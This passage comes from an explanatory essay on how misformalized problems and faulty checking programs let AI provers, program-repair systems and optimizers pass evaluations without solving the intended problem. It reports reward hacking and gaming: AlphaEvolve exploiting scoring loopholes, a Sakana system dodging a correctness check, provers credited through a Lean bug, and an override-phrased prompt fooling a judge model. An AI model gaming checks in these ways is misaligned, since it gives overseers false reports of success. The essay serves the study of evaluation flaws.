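About 87% of the repairs were at the translation level. In Problem 1054, a misplaced bracket in the Lean version changed the question from whether $f(n)/n$ grows without limit along some sequence of $n$ to whether $f(n)/n$ is itself infinite for infinitely many $n$, which is impossible because $f(n)$ is a whole number. Another statement concerned polynomials whose coefficients are all odd. In Lean, a polynomial has a coefficient for every power of $x$, and those above its degree are zero. Zero is even, so no polynomial qualified. A theorem about all such polynomials would have been true because there were none, just as the requirement on the arbiter was met because it never received a request.

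Formalizing a problem can expose conditions that its informal text leaves out, as happened with Problem 978. Its second part was to determine whether $f(n)$ is $(k-2)$-power-free for infinitely many $n$, where $f$ is a polynomial of degree $k$ with integer coefficients that doesn't factor. A number is $(k-2)$-power-free if no prime's $(k-2)$th power divides it. After several attempts to formalize this, the website's version gained three conditions: $k$ must exceed 3, $k$ must not be a power of two, and no prime's $(k-2)$th power may divide every value of $f$.

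Two of these conditions are easy to justify. If $k=3$, then $f(n)$ must not be divisible by any prime, so it must be 1 or −1, and a cubic takes those values only finitely often. For the condition on primes, consider

$$f(n)=n(n+1)(n+2)(n+3)(n+4)+8 .$$

This polynomial has degree 5 and doesn't factor. The product of five consecutive integers is divisible by 120, and so by 8, which means 8 divides every value of $f$. Since $8=2^3$ and $k-2=3$, no value is cube-free, and the answer to the question as originally written is no. A number theorist would probably have excluded such a polynomial automatically.

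The only mathematical error was in Problem 728, which was to find whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $n$ such that $a!\,b!$ divides $n!\,(a+b-n)!$, where $a$ and $b$ are both greater than $\varepsilon n$ and $a+b$ exceeds $n+C\log n$. For any $\varepsilon$ below 1 and large enough $n$, the trivial choice $a=b=n$ meets these conditions, because both expressions equal $n!\,n!$ and $2n$ exceeds $n+C\log n$. The repaired version considers small $\varepsilon$ and adds an upper limit, $a+b<n+C'\log n$, which rules out this choice for large $n$.

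Some questions ask for an answer as well as a proof, which creates another way to satisfy Lean without giving the intended answer. For example, a question might ask for the value of $\tfrac12\times 2$ without specifying the type of number. Lean would accept 1 if the numbers are fractions, but it would also accept 0 if they are natural numbers, because division then rounds down and $\tfrac12$ becomes 0. Contributors to the collection must therefore declare the answer's type in advance. Lean still can't check whether an answer is informative. If a question asks for the set of all numbers with some property, a solver could try to answer "the set of all numbers with that property".

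People review every new statement, and the project also checks the statements by regularly running AI provers, including Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, to prove or disprove them. People then inspect whatever succeeds. *Formal Conjectures* reports that these inspections mostly reveal misformalizations. Alexeev had the same experience with Aristotle. When he tried to formalize a published counterexample to Problem 56 in which a parameter equals 212, Aristotle found a trivial one with parameters like 2, because the conjecture lacked a hypothesis. In Problem 480, it exploited a condition that should have excluded $n=0$ but excluded $m=0$ instead.

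Contributors also add test statements, which are small facts that should be true if a definition is right. The collection has 2,144 of them, 2,103 with proofs. For the polynomials with odd coefficients, a good test would have been that $1+x$ is such a polynomial, which nobody could have proved from the faulty definition.

AI provers find an error when it makes a statement easy to prove or refute. If the error turns one hard problem into another, they fail, as they would have failed on the correct version. So the 291 repairs may not be representative of the errors that remain. People later checked 100 statements that the project had picked at random from everything except the open problems, and found at least 14 unfaithful ones. Of these, 4 were unprovable as written and 3 were weaker than intended. The other 7 had changed slightly in meaning but were still valid problems of at least the original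 difficulty, so AI attempts would give little reason to suspect them.

Another advantage of the collection is that it publishes statements before anyone has a proof. When the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in July 2026, it could be confirmed against an existing statement that nobody could have adjusted to fit the result.

### Faults in the benchmarks

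Developers test AI provers on fixed sets of formal problems, and misformalized problems distort the scores. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, audited five widely used Lean benchmarks in 13 variants, with a total of about 10,000 problems. Their automatic checkers produced 4,833 findings. For 398 of these, the checkers also produced a proof of the fault, such as a counterexample or a contradiction among the hypotheses.

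Several variants are copies of the same benchmark, and one fault can appear in each of them, so these numbers are not error rates. Half of the 398, or 199, came from a single benchmark, ProverBench, whose files declared certain facts as axioms. Lean accepts an axiom without proof, so a solver could just cite it. Another 79 were counterexamples.

Most of the remaining findings concern operations that Lean defines even where ordinary mathematics does not. Dividing by zero gives 0, and so does subtracting 3 from 2 in the natural numbers. For each division in a statement, the checker tries to prove from the hypotheses that the divisor isn't zero, and it reports a finding if it can't. It treats subtractions, square roots and logarithms similarly.

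An exercise in the benchmark FormalMath compares the set $M$ of numbers $a^2+1$ with the set $N$ of numbers $b^2-4b+5$, where $a$ and $b$ are positive integers. $M$ is $\{2, 5, 10, \dots\}$ and $N$ is $\{1, 2, 5, 10, \dots\}$, so $N$ contains all of $M$ and one more number, as the exercise claims. In Lean's natural numbers, however, $b^2-4b$ is 0 for every $b$ up to 4, so $N$ becomes $\{5, 10, 17, \dots\}$. The claim is then false, because $M$ contains 2 and $N$ does not.

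A warning from the checker doesn't prove a fault, since the condition that seems to be missing may be somewhere the checker can't detect it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues labelled 55 warnings by hand and judged 42 to be real.

They also describe a theorem with contradictory hypotheses from an earlier version of the benchmark CombiBench. It concerned an infinite word that repeats with minimal period $N$. The Lean version expressed minimality by requiring that no number smaller than $N$ be a period. But 0 is smaller than $N$, and shifting a word by 0 places leaves it unchanged, so 0 satisfies the Lean definition of a period. No word could satisfy this hypothesis, so an AI prover could derive a contradiction and prove the theorem without doing any combinatorics. Considering only periods greater than 0 fixes the error.

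Static checkers can't detect an omission if the remaining theorem is still sensible. One Olympiad problem asks for a proof of an inequality and for the cases of equality, but the Lean version contains only the inequality. A textbook exercise asks for a proof that any group with 312 elements has a normal Sylow $p$-subgroup for some prime $p$ dividing 312. The Lean version doesn't require $p$ to be prime, so a solver can choose $p=1$ and use the subgroup that contains only the identity element. Someone has to compare the formal text with the informal one to find such faults.

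That comparison is difficult for experts too. The audit lists a linear algebra exercise as faulty because its Lean version omits a condition the audit calls essential, that a certain space be finite-dimensional. But the theorem is also true in infinite dimensions given the axiom of choice, one of Lean's standard axioms. The Lean version is therefore more general than the exercise, and a proof of it would also prove the exercise.

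Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested AI models as reviewers on 92 problems, most of which had faults known from earlier reports or corrected versions. The models had to decide whether each problem contained each of six kinds of error, which makes 552 decisions. The three models gave these results with extended reasoning switched on.

| Model | Real errors found | Alarms that were correct | All decisions correct |
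|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 30% | 68.1% |
| Gemini Flash | 85% | 30% | 65.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91% | 24% | 54.6% |

The models missed few errors, but at least two out of three of their alarms were false. They were best at spotting wrong definitions and missing conditions, and worst where the encoding had subtly changed the meaning. These models date from 2025, so current ones may do better. Such models can reduce the number of problems experts have to read, but only somewhat, because of the false alarms.

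Faults in a benchmark can raise or lower scores. For the audit, Ammanamanchi and colleagues picked 20 problems with proven faults that made them unprovable, and two AI provers solved none of them. After the team corrected the statements, one prover solved 3 and the other 2. Weakened statements raise scores instead. When the team tested provers on a version of the benchmark ProofNet in which people had repaired such statements, the scores fell.

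### Correct answers to questions nobody meant to ask

A problem can also be misread when no formal language is involved. In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, an AI research agent that writes proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, on the 700 Erdős problems that Bloom's website then listed as open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) reports that Aletheia's verifier passed 212 answers as possibly correct. Mathematicians set 12 aside as ambiguous and graded the other 200. They found 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct, but only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős intended.

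The other 50 proofs were valid but, in the team's judgement, mathematically meaningless. Most used conventions or definitions that differed from the website's, which nobody had given Aletheia. "Convolution", for instance, can mean additive or Dirichlet convolution. In other cases, the website or Erdős himself had left out or miscopied part of the problem. Including the website's definitions in the prompt would probably have raised the share of meaningful proofs above 13 in 63.

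An unexpectedly easy proof often reveals such a fault, as it did for Problem 124, but Problem 75 had no such warning sign. Aletheia found a correct solution to a nontrivial problem, which the website had copied accurately from a paper by Erdős. Feng and colleagues learned that Erdős's own formulation was flawed only after they consulted outside experts.

In *DeepMind's Aletheia Erdos problem* (Asher, 2026), another discussion among Lean users, Joseph Myers observed that formal proofs could help graders separate the 137 flawed answers from the 63 correct ones, but would do less to show whether an answer was interesting. Kevin Barreto, a member of the team, replied that he had pushed for automatic formalization, but that the others had turned it down because of the effort needed to check that the formal statements were right.

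Sometimes experts can't settle what a question means, because its wording allows several reasonable readings. The first part of Problem 741 concerns a set $A$ of natural numbers for which the sums of two members of $A$ form a set of positive density. The question is whether we can always split $A$ into two parts so that the sums within each part also have positive density. The density of a set is the limit, as $N$ grows, of the fraction of the numbers up to $N$ that belong to it. But the fraction may not approach a limit. For the numbers with an odd number of digits, it is about 0.91 at 999 and about 0.09 at 9,999, and it keeps swinging between roughly these values. Mathematicians therefore distinguish the *upper density*, here 10/11, from the *lower density*, here 1/11. A set has an exact density only if the two are equal.

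AlphaProof Nexus, a later Google DeepMind system, settled two of the readings. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that it disproved the claim for exact density and proved it for upper density. The lower-density version remained open. The website now marks the problem as solved.

The same run covered 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine, which belonged to seven problems. By Adamczewski and Bloom's count, the system unambiguously resolved four of the seven. Whether it resolved Problem 741 depended on how the problem was read. It settled two of the three parts of another problem and proved only a variant of the last. For their own benchmark of open Erdős problems, Bloom chose one question wherever a problem allowed several, picking the one he thought best captured the problem's spirit, which was usually the hardest.

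## Incomplete tests and faulty checking programs

When a program crashes on a certain file, its users agree that a repaired version should read the file and otherwise behave as before. Testing for this is harder, because any set of tests covers only some of the ways a program can go wrong.

### Repairs that removed the broken feature

GenProg, a well-known system for automatic program repair, uses an evolutionary algorithm. It starts from the source code of a faulty program and a set of tests, at least one of which fails because of the fault. It makes variants of the program by deleting statements or copying in others from elsewhere in the same code, runs the tests on each variant, and breeds the next generation from the variants that pass the most tests. If a variant passes every test, GenProg reports the changes as a patch. Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt, Forrest and Weimer gave their main result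 in the title of a 2012 paper, *A systematic study of automated program repair: Fixing 55 out of 105 bugs for $8 each*.

In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) reexamined these patches and those of two related systems, RSRepair and AE. For 37 of GenProg's 55 bugs, none of the reported patches gave the right output even on the tests used to accept them. Some of the test scripts checked only the exit code, a number that a program returns when it ends, normally 0 if there was no error. A patched program could therefore print the wrong output, or nothing, and still pass.

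Qi and colleagues then checked which of the remaining patches really removed the fault.

| System | Bugs reported as fixed | Bugs with a patch that gave the right test outputs | Bugs correctly fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 |

These counts don't depend on opinion, because the team has a test for every incorrect patch that the patched program fails. Judging by the projects' histories, 36 of the 105 listed bugs were deliberate changes to the software's behavior, so there was nothing to repair.

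GenProg had produced 110 patches that gave the right test outputs, and 104 of them amounted to a single deletion. They either removed a line or block of code or inserted a statement that made the program leave a function or stop before that code ran. For example, if a program crashes when it opens a certain kind of image, a patch that stops it from opening such images will pass a test that only checks for a crash. The other tests will still pass unless one of them needs the deleted code. Some of GenProg's patches deleted security checks, creating new vulnerabilities.

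Qi and colleagues built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality, to see how far deletion alone would go. It found patches that produced the right test outputs for 27 bugs and correct patches for 3, so it did at least as well as each of the more elaborate systems. Deletion is evidently the right fix for a few bugs. Qi and colleagues don't recommend Kali for repairing software, but its patches often point to the exact lines that a programmer needs to change.

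They also reran GenProg on the bugs it had patched incorrectly, using corrected scripts and extra tests that exposed the bad patches. It produced no patches at all. One possible reason is that its search space contained few correct patches. A later system's search space contained correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, and GenProg could have generated only 3 of those patches. Another possible reason is that the score rarely rewarded partial progress. In most cases only one test failed at the start, so a variant could raise the score only by passing every test. As with the row of switches that raises the score only when all 20 are right, an evolutionary search then has no intermediate improvements to select. RSRepair, which searches at random, reportedly found its patches faster than GenProg.

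People had examined GenProg's patches before 2015 without reporting a problem. In one study, developers answered questions about maintaining patched code as accurately for GenProg's patches as for human-written ones, and with less effort. Qi and colleagues point out that this is less surprising if most of the patches just delete something. The study gives no indication that any of the developers thought the patches were wrong, but nobody had asked them whether the patches worked.

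### Scores better than the best possible

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, also evolves programs, but a language model writes the changes. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried it on 67 mathematical problems. In most of these, the goal is to find an object, such as an arrangement of points, that scores as high or as low as possible. In the mode the team used most, each evolved program searches for the best object it can find in a fixed amount of time. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known solution for 23 problems, matched it for 36 and fell short of it for the other 8.

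The mathematicians had to write a scoring program for each problem, and AlphaEvolve repeatedly found loopholes in these programs. One problem was to find the lowest possible triangle density of a large network with a given edge density $\rho$. Edge density is the fraction of all pairs of points that are joined, and triangle density is the fraction of all triples in which every pair is joined. Alexander Razborov had already found the curve that gives this minimum for every $\rho$, and the team wanted to see if AlphaEvolve could rediscover it. AlphaEvolve had to supply 100 networks, each of which gives one point on a graph of triangle density against edge density. The scoring program connected neighbouring points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, which AlphaEvolve had to minimize. The area was soon smaller than the area under Razborov's curve, which is impossible for a valid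 answer.

Using straight lines was the mistake. A network with $\rho=\tfrac12$ need not contain any triangles, because we can split its points into two equal groups and join only points from different groups. With $\rho=\tfrac23$, the lowest possible triangle density is $\tfrac29$. Halfway between, at $\rho=\tfrac7{12}$, the straight line gives $\tfrac19$, or 0.111, but the true minimum, given by Razborov's formula, is 0.119. The true curve bulges above the straight line between such points, and AlphaEvolve had placed its networks so that the lines cut off as much of the bulges as possible.

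The team replaced the lines with limits that they could prove. Removing edges never adds triangles, and adding edges raises the triangle density by at most three times the rise in edge density. If a network has edge density $\rho_i$ and triangle density $t_i$, the true minimum $C$ therefore satisfies

$$C(\rho)\le t_i \ \text{ for } \rho\le\rho_i, \qquad C(\rho)\le t_i+3(\rho-\rho_i)\ \text{ for } \rho>\rho_i .$$

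The new scoring program takes the lowest of these limits at each $\rho$ and measures the area under the resulting curve, which can't be smaller than the true area. For the two networks above, it gives 0.222 at the halfway point. That is much too high, but the only way to lower it is to supply better networks. With this score, AlphaEvolve converged to the correct curve.

A surprising result can also mean that the mathematicians were wrong. In a problem about the roots of polynomials, the team believed they knew exactly which pairs of parameters make an inequality true. To confirm this, they asked AlphaEvolve to find polynomials that violate the inequality for other pairs. The results did not match their prediction. When they inspected the polynomials, they realized they had overlooked a consequence of their own condition that the roots add up to zero. This led them to conjecture two new inequalities,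 which Tang has since proved.

### Rounding, sampling and exact arithmetic

Other loopholes came from the way computers handle numbers. Erdős asked if every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices at the same distance from it. AlphaEvolve searched for a counterexample, a polygon in which every vertex has four others at the same distance from it. Computers usually round distances, so the first scoring program treated distances as equal if they agreed to high precision. AlphaEvolve put many of the vertices in almost the same place, so that their distances from another vertex counted as equal.

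This works better than one might expect. Suppose two vertices are a small distance $\delta$ apart, and a third vertex is one unit from the first, at right angles to the line between them. Its distances to the two differ by

$$\sqrt{1+\delta^2}-1\approx\tfrac12\delta^2 .$$

If the two vertices are a millionth apart, the distances differ by only half a trillionth. The team's new score divided the error by the square of the polygon's shortest side, so bunching the vertices together no longer improved the score. AlphaEvolve then found polygons in which every vertex has three others at equal distance, which mathematicians already knew existed, but none in which every vertex has four.

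The first problem the team tried went wrong because of numerical integration. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the scoring program estimated the necessary integrals. Every attempt ended with a highly irregular function and an impossibly high score. For example, a program that samples $1+\sin^2(100\pi x)$ at every hundredth always gets the value 1, so it estimates the integral from 0 to 1 as 1 when it is 1.5. The score in this problem has the square of such an integral in its denominator, so this error alone would multiply the score by 2.25. For similar problems, the team later allowed only step functions with a fixed step width. Their integrals are finite sums, so the scoring program cannot miss variation between sampling points.

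Rounding can also make a function's sign wrong. Another problem depends on where a function last changes sign. The polynomial

$$x^2-2x+(1-10^{-20})$$

is negative in a tiny interval around 1. Standard computer arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, so it stores the constant as 1, which turns the polynomial into $(x-1)^2$, and that is never negative. Georgiev and colleagues wrote two scoring programs for this problem. The first used ordinary rounded numbers and was fast, but they call it "leaky". The second used exact fractions and was slower but more reliable.

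Checking solutions exactly can also restrict the search. A program can't rely on rounded coordinates to decide whether a point lies exactly on a line, so for a problem about points and lines, the team allowed only points with whole-number coordinates and lines with rational slopes and intercepts. This excludes some arrangements in the plane, possibly including the best one.

Where exact calculation was impractical, the team counted only what they could prove. The moving sofa problem is to find the largest shape that fits around a corner in a corridor. AlphaEvolve proposed a path as a series of positions, and the scoring program calculated the largest shape that could follow it. A shape can be inside the corridor at every listed position and still cut through a wall between two of them, so the program counted only the parts that provably stayed inside throughout. For a three-dimensional corridor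 with two turns, this gave a volume of at least 1.81. The team estimates the sofa's true volume at 1.84, but even the proven minimum exceeds their estimates for two earlier designs, about 1.74 and 1.77.

A numerical tolerance is harmless if a proof shows that any solution within it can be made exact. In eleven dimensions, AlphaEvolve found 593 non-overlapping unit spheres that all touch a central unit sphere, one more than the previous record. The computed arrangement had a total error of less than about $10^{-20}$, but mathematicians proved that an arrangement this close to a valid one can be turned into an exact solution.

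If a test includes a language model, a solution can exploit that model through wording. In a side experiment, AlphaEvolve had to solve logic puzzles by questioning a cheaper language model that played characters who might lie. One question that earned a perfect score announced a critical system override and told the model to answer only with the truth.

### A speed-up of 150 times

In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, a system in which language models rewrite small programs for Nvidia's graphics chips to make them faster. The company reported that common operations ran 10 to 100 times as fast. Outside programmers soon timed some of the code, and one found that a program listed as about 150 times faster was actually about three times slower. Sakana AI then acknowledged that its system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation program, which in some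 cases let it avoid the check for correct results.

A test program can have this kind of flaw if it runs the trusted version first and then gives the new version the same memory for its answer. The correct answer is still there, so a new version that does nothing runs very fast and passes the comparison.

A rough calculation can expose this kind of result. A program that needs all of its input has to read it at least once, so if a chip can move 2 terabytes a second, reading 4 gigabytes takes at least 2 milliseconds. A measured time of 0.1 milliseconds would mean that the program had skipped most of the work, even if its output matched the expected output.

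### Proofs that never reached the kernel

Checking a proof with Lean's kernel should be much safer than running a few tests, but the surrounding software has to pass the proof to the kernel. People and AI systems usually write Lean proofs with *tactics*, commands that carry out one or more proof steps. The tactic `apply?` searches the library for a theorem that would complete the current step and suggests it. Until someone inserts the suggestion, the proof has a gap, and Lean normally gives a warning.

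In versions of Lean before 4.20.0, a bug could suppress this warning. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, `apply?` could report success although no theorem had passed the ordinary kernel check. An evaluation program that checked only for errors and warnings would then record a proof. The audit identifies at least three such cases among the proofs credited to DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a prover from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Two came from its smaller, 7-billion-parameter model and were supposed solutions to problems in PutnamBench, a collection drawn from an American undergraduate competition.

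DeepSeek's April 2025 paper reported that the small model had solved 13 PutnamBench problems that the 671-billion-parameter version had not. The paper described this as a skill discovered through reinforcement learning, and pointed to a technique for handling the sizes of finite sets that the small model used often and the large one did not. The bug better explains at least two of the small model's proofs.

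Reinforcement learning makes a loophole like this worse. The prover is rewarded whenever the checking program accepts a proof, and training reinforces the tactics that earned the reward, so a faulty tactic that succeeds once by accident can become common. Ammanamanchi and colleagues expect provers trained this way to exploit any loophole that increases their reward, and recommend using the strictest available checks during training as well as in the final evaluation.

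### The "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture

The kernel itself failed in July 2026, when it accepted a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published the "disproof", which was produced in Lean with AI assistance and left no gaps.

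The supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture was invalid because it relied on a *soundness bug*, an error in a checker that lets it accept a proof of something false. In Lean, a proof is an expression, and the kernel checks that the expression has the type corresponding to the theorem. According to Lean's release note of 28 July 2026, the kernel's handling of certain nested data types was incomplete and bypassed this check. A malicious program could therefore get the kernel to accept a proof of False, or of any other statement. The bug was unrelated to the Collatz conjecture, and could equally have been used to "prove" that the conjecture is true.

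*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, posted by skybrian on a discussion site, quotes the Lean team's post-mortem. According to the post-mortem, ordinary Lean code could not trigger the bug because another part of Lean catches the faulty expression first. The "disproof" used a program that passed its definitions directly to the kernel. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the "disproof" to a short proof of False and reported it, and the developers had a fix an hour later.

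Kumar's file also passed an outdated version of *nanoda*, a separate checker that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language. This version checked the part that the kernel skipped, but it had an unrelated bug that let through an expression in the file. Jeremy Chen had already reported the bug, and the corrected version came out about a week before Gopinathan's report. A third checker, *lean4lean*, had the same fault as the kernel because its code for these data types was adapted from the kernel's.

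The accounts differ on how deliberate this was. The release note credits Kumar with discovering the kernel bug and showing that one proof can exploit faults in both checkers. According to the post-mortem, the proof was also built to get past both, but the AI model played a larger part. Kumar thought it was a coincidence that the two bugs became known so close together, but could not rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that the timing was due to models becoming strong enough to find such a bug. Neither account makes clear whether Kumar asked the model for a bug or for a disproof. A person published the file, so it is not evidence that an AI system attacked its checker unprompted.

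The developers have since turned the bug into a public test, Lean's *Test "nested-unused-param"*. In its results table, 15 of the 19 programs reject the bad proof. An old version of the official kernel and a program that reads the file without checking it both accept the proof. The other two give no usable verdict.

### What Comparator checks

The organization that develops Lean also maintains *Comparator*, a tool for checking proofs from someone who may be trying to cheat. Adamczewski and Bloom use it in their benchmark of Erdős problems. The AI system works in one isolated environment, where it can change anything, including its copy of Lean. Only the text of its proof leaves that environment. Comparator then processes the text in a second environment, along with a trusted copy of the statement.

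The checker first makes sure that the submission proves the same theorem as the trusted copy, with an identical statement and identical definitions for every term the statement relies on. Otherwise a submission could, for example, redefine "prime" so that no number is prime, and any theorem about all primes would hold automatically.

Comparator also checks which axioms the proof uses and allows only Lean's standard three. This excludes proofs that assume the result, because both an added axiom and the usual placeholder for a missing step appear among the proof's axioms. It also excludes `native_decide`, a tactic that runs compiled code and accepts the result without having the kernel verify it. Compiler bugs have made it possible to prove False this way.

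Finally, Comparator rechecks the whole proof with the kernel and ignores whatever Lean reported when it first compiled the file. Lean can run arbitrary programs during compilation, which could switch off the kernel check or tamper with the result. Comparator therefore compiles the submission in a sandbox, which restricts what the submission can change on the computer, and does the final check outside the sandbox.

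Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that Comparator does not address the `apply?` bug. This is hard to reconcile with Adamczewski and Bloom's description, since a theorem that never passed the kernel should fail when Comparator sends it there. The accounts may differ because the two teams had different versions of Lean or Comparator in mind.

Users still have to trust the kernel, the sandbox and Comparator itself. The Collatz bug worked even with Comparator because the second check used the same faulty kernel as the first. Users must also trust that the reference copy is formalized correctly.

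### Checkers written for a single problem

Many mathematical problems have no Lean version, and some benchmarks check each of these problems with its own program. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, did this for *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, a collection of 50 unsolved problems. The solution to each is something hard to find but easy to test, such as a particular graph or polynomial. In July 2026 Epoch AI removed two of the problems because their checking programs "would not detect correct solutions with high enough fidelity".

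The wording suggests that the programs might have rejected correct answers. In the other cases here, the checker accepted too much, and somebody eventually found the error by examining the winning solution. If a checker rejects a correct answer, there may be no winning solution to examine, and the problem just looks unsolved. An unsolved problem would not have attracted attention in this collection, because Epoch AI estimates that 10 to 40% of the problems have no solution of the required form. A checker can confirm that a proposed graph works, but every attempt will fail if no such graph exists.

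Some tasks in *HorizonMath*, another benchmark of unsolved problems, ask for an exact formula for a number that mathematicians know only as a long decimal. The checker accepts a formula if its value matches that decimal to high precision. The easiest way to pass is to write down the decimal itself, so the benchmark uses a language model to reject such answers.

A formula that looks legitimate can still match the target number by accident. With 20 symbols, there are about $6.6\times10^{20}$ strings of 16 symbols. Most are not valid formulas, and many of the rest have the same value, but a search through slightly longer strings could match 20 digits of almost any number. *HorizonMath* therefore treats the formulas it accepts as conjectures until someone proves them.

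Epoch AI's newer benchmark, by Adamczewski and Bloom, requires Lean proofs instead and needs no separate checking program for each problem. If a conjecture is false, an AI system can still solve the task by proving its negation. However, a system can find a correct argument and still fail, because Lean's library may lack standard results that the argument depends on, and proving those from scratch can take more work than the argument itself.

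## How the flaws came to light

In nearly all of these cases the flawed solution had passed its check, so something else had to reveal the flaw. A natural guess is that misposed problems are often discovered only when someone understands a solution. Two papers make a similar but weaker claim, that solutions expose flaws, and leave open whether anybody has to understand the solution first. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* says evolution often reveals that researchers "asked for something far different from what they thought they were asking for", and that unacceptable results can start discussions that lead to a more explicit understanding of the problem. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel covering other kinds of AI, refers to measures of success "that we later realize" are badly designed.

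### Noticing and diagnosing

We can separate *noticing*, or coming to suspect that something is wrong, from *diagnosing*, or finding out which part of the specification is at fault. In the vinegar case, Anne Dantzig noticed the problem and her husband diagnosed it.

The two steps can be far apart or almost simultaneous. Dharna and colleagues quote Jakob Foerster on an experiment in which AI agents learned to fight small battles in the computer game StarCraft II. The rewards kept rising, and the team thought training was going as planned. When they looked at the battles, they saw that the agents ran outside the area where the experiment controlled them, and the game's built-in AI took over and fought rather well for them. Looking at the battles completed both steps, although nothing in the scores had prompted the team to look.

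In another experiment, an agent playing the dungeon game NetHack had to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down. It succeeded in 40% of its attempts, which no earlier method had managed. The researchers read through its moves and found that it never left the first level. It looked for a yellow mould and ate it, causing hallucinations that made monsters change their appearance at random. Eventually a nearby monster looked like the Oracle, and the checking program counted this as success.

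An unusually low score can also raise suspicion. In 1996, Moriarty and Miikkulainen were evolving controllers for a simulated robot arm when the search began to take five times as long as before. The arm was reaching its targets by turning its elbow away and whipping it back to swing the whole robot round. It had to move this way because its main motor had stopped working when the researchers modified the simulator, and the controller was a good solution for a robot with that fault.

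The table below lists 17 of the cases from the previous sections.

| Case | What first raised suspicion | What identified the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Dantzig's vinegar | An absurd item on the menu | Tracing its score to a zero in the data |
| Dantzig's bouillon cubes | An odd menu and the taste of brine | A doctor's remark about salt |
| Sims's swimmers | Impossible speeds | Linking the twitching to the simulator's time steps |
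| Checkerboard structures | Squares exactly as large as the elements | Working out how the elements deform |
| Feldt's landing aircraft | Nearly perfect scores at once | Checking the simulator |
| AlphaEvolve's networks | A score below the proven minimum | Seeing what the straight lines cut off |
| Erdős Problem 124 | A surprisingly easy proof | Comparing two versions of the problem |
| The Collatz "disproof" | A famous conjecture apparently refuted | Reducing it to a short proof of False |
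| Thompson's tone detector | Worse output at other temperatures | Circuit analysis, still incomplete |
| Drela's airfoil | High drag at other lift coefficients | Seeing what each bump did to the airflow |
| Ribbed plates | More ribs on every finer mesh | Theory showing that no best design exists |
| AI CUDA Engineer | Slow code when outsiders timed it | Finding the memory exploit |
| GenProg's patches | Wrong outputs when another team reran them | Reading the patches and test scripts |
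| IBM's vacuous passes | An automatic warning | Engineers inspecting the design and formula |
| Number sets in FormalMath | An automatic warning | A counterexample caused by Lean's subtraction |
| The evolved radio | An irregular trace on an oscilloscope | Tests of the circuit's inputs |
| Erdős Problem 75 | Nothing in the solution | Outside experts |

In the first eight rows, people became suspicious because a result or score clashed with their expectations. In the next five, they became suspicious because a solution did badly or changed when somebody tried it under other conditions. None of these suspicions began with an understanding of the solution.

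Understanding the solution matters much more for diagnosing a flaw than for noticing it. In ten of the 17 cases, somebody found the flaw at least partly by working out why the solution scored well. This count is rough because several rows are debatable. Feldt, for example, found the overflow by inspecting the simulator, but he also had to see that his controllers were producing enormous forces. The claim therefore holds up fairly well if "discovered" means "diagnosed", but badly if it means "noticed".

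Some cases count against even the weaker version. The checker that reported the FormalMath exercise needed no solution, because the error was visible in the statement. The mathematicians who graded a correct solution to Problem 75 saw no sign that the problem was flawed. Someone who understands a solution knows how it meets the specification, but they also have to know what the problem was for to see that the specification is wrong. Dantzig could have explained exactly why bouillon cubes scored well without knowing that the requirements set no limit on salt.

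In other cases, people noticed the flaw only after seeing how the solution worked. Researchers at Google DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained a neural network to control the magnetic coils of a tokamak, a machine that confines the hot gas for nuclear fusion. One early controller held the gas stable for two seconds, which the physicists had not thought possible. It did this using coils intended for a different purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. Nothing had broken and the score was good, but the physicists knew what the coils were for. They asked the team never to use that controller again, and the team retrained it without those coils.

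An expert can sometimes recognize a bad solution by looking at it, without knowing how it earned its score. Marc Schoenauer's team used an evolutionary algorithm to infer underground rock layers from the echoes of controlled explosions. The resulting layouts scored very high, and the team was delighted until an expert said that nobody with even slight experience of seismic data could accept them. The layouts were chaotic piles of many-sided rocks.

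### Flaws that left no record

We can't tell from the table how often understanding is necessary, because it includes only flaws that somebody found. Suppose 100 problems are misposed. In 50 of them the flaw produces an odd result, and people find 40 of these flaws. In the other 50 the result looks normal, and people find only 2. About 95% of the flaws on record would then be ones that produced an odd result, although only half of all the flaws did. A thorough understanding of the solution might be the only way to find the 48 unnoticed flaws whose results look normal, or even that might not reveal them.

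This bias could get worse as optimizers improve. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that when AI agents do research, optimization pressure concentrates their mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them. If reviewers reject every error they notice and the agents learn from the rejections, the remaining errors are the ones reviewers miss. Similarly, a system trained on Anne Dantzig's approval would have learned to print menus that looked fine to her, even if they had flaws she didn't notice.

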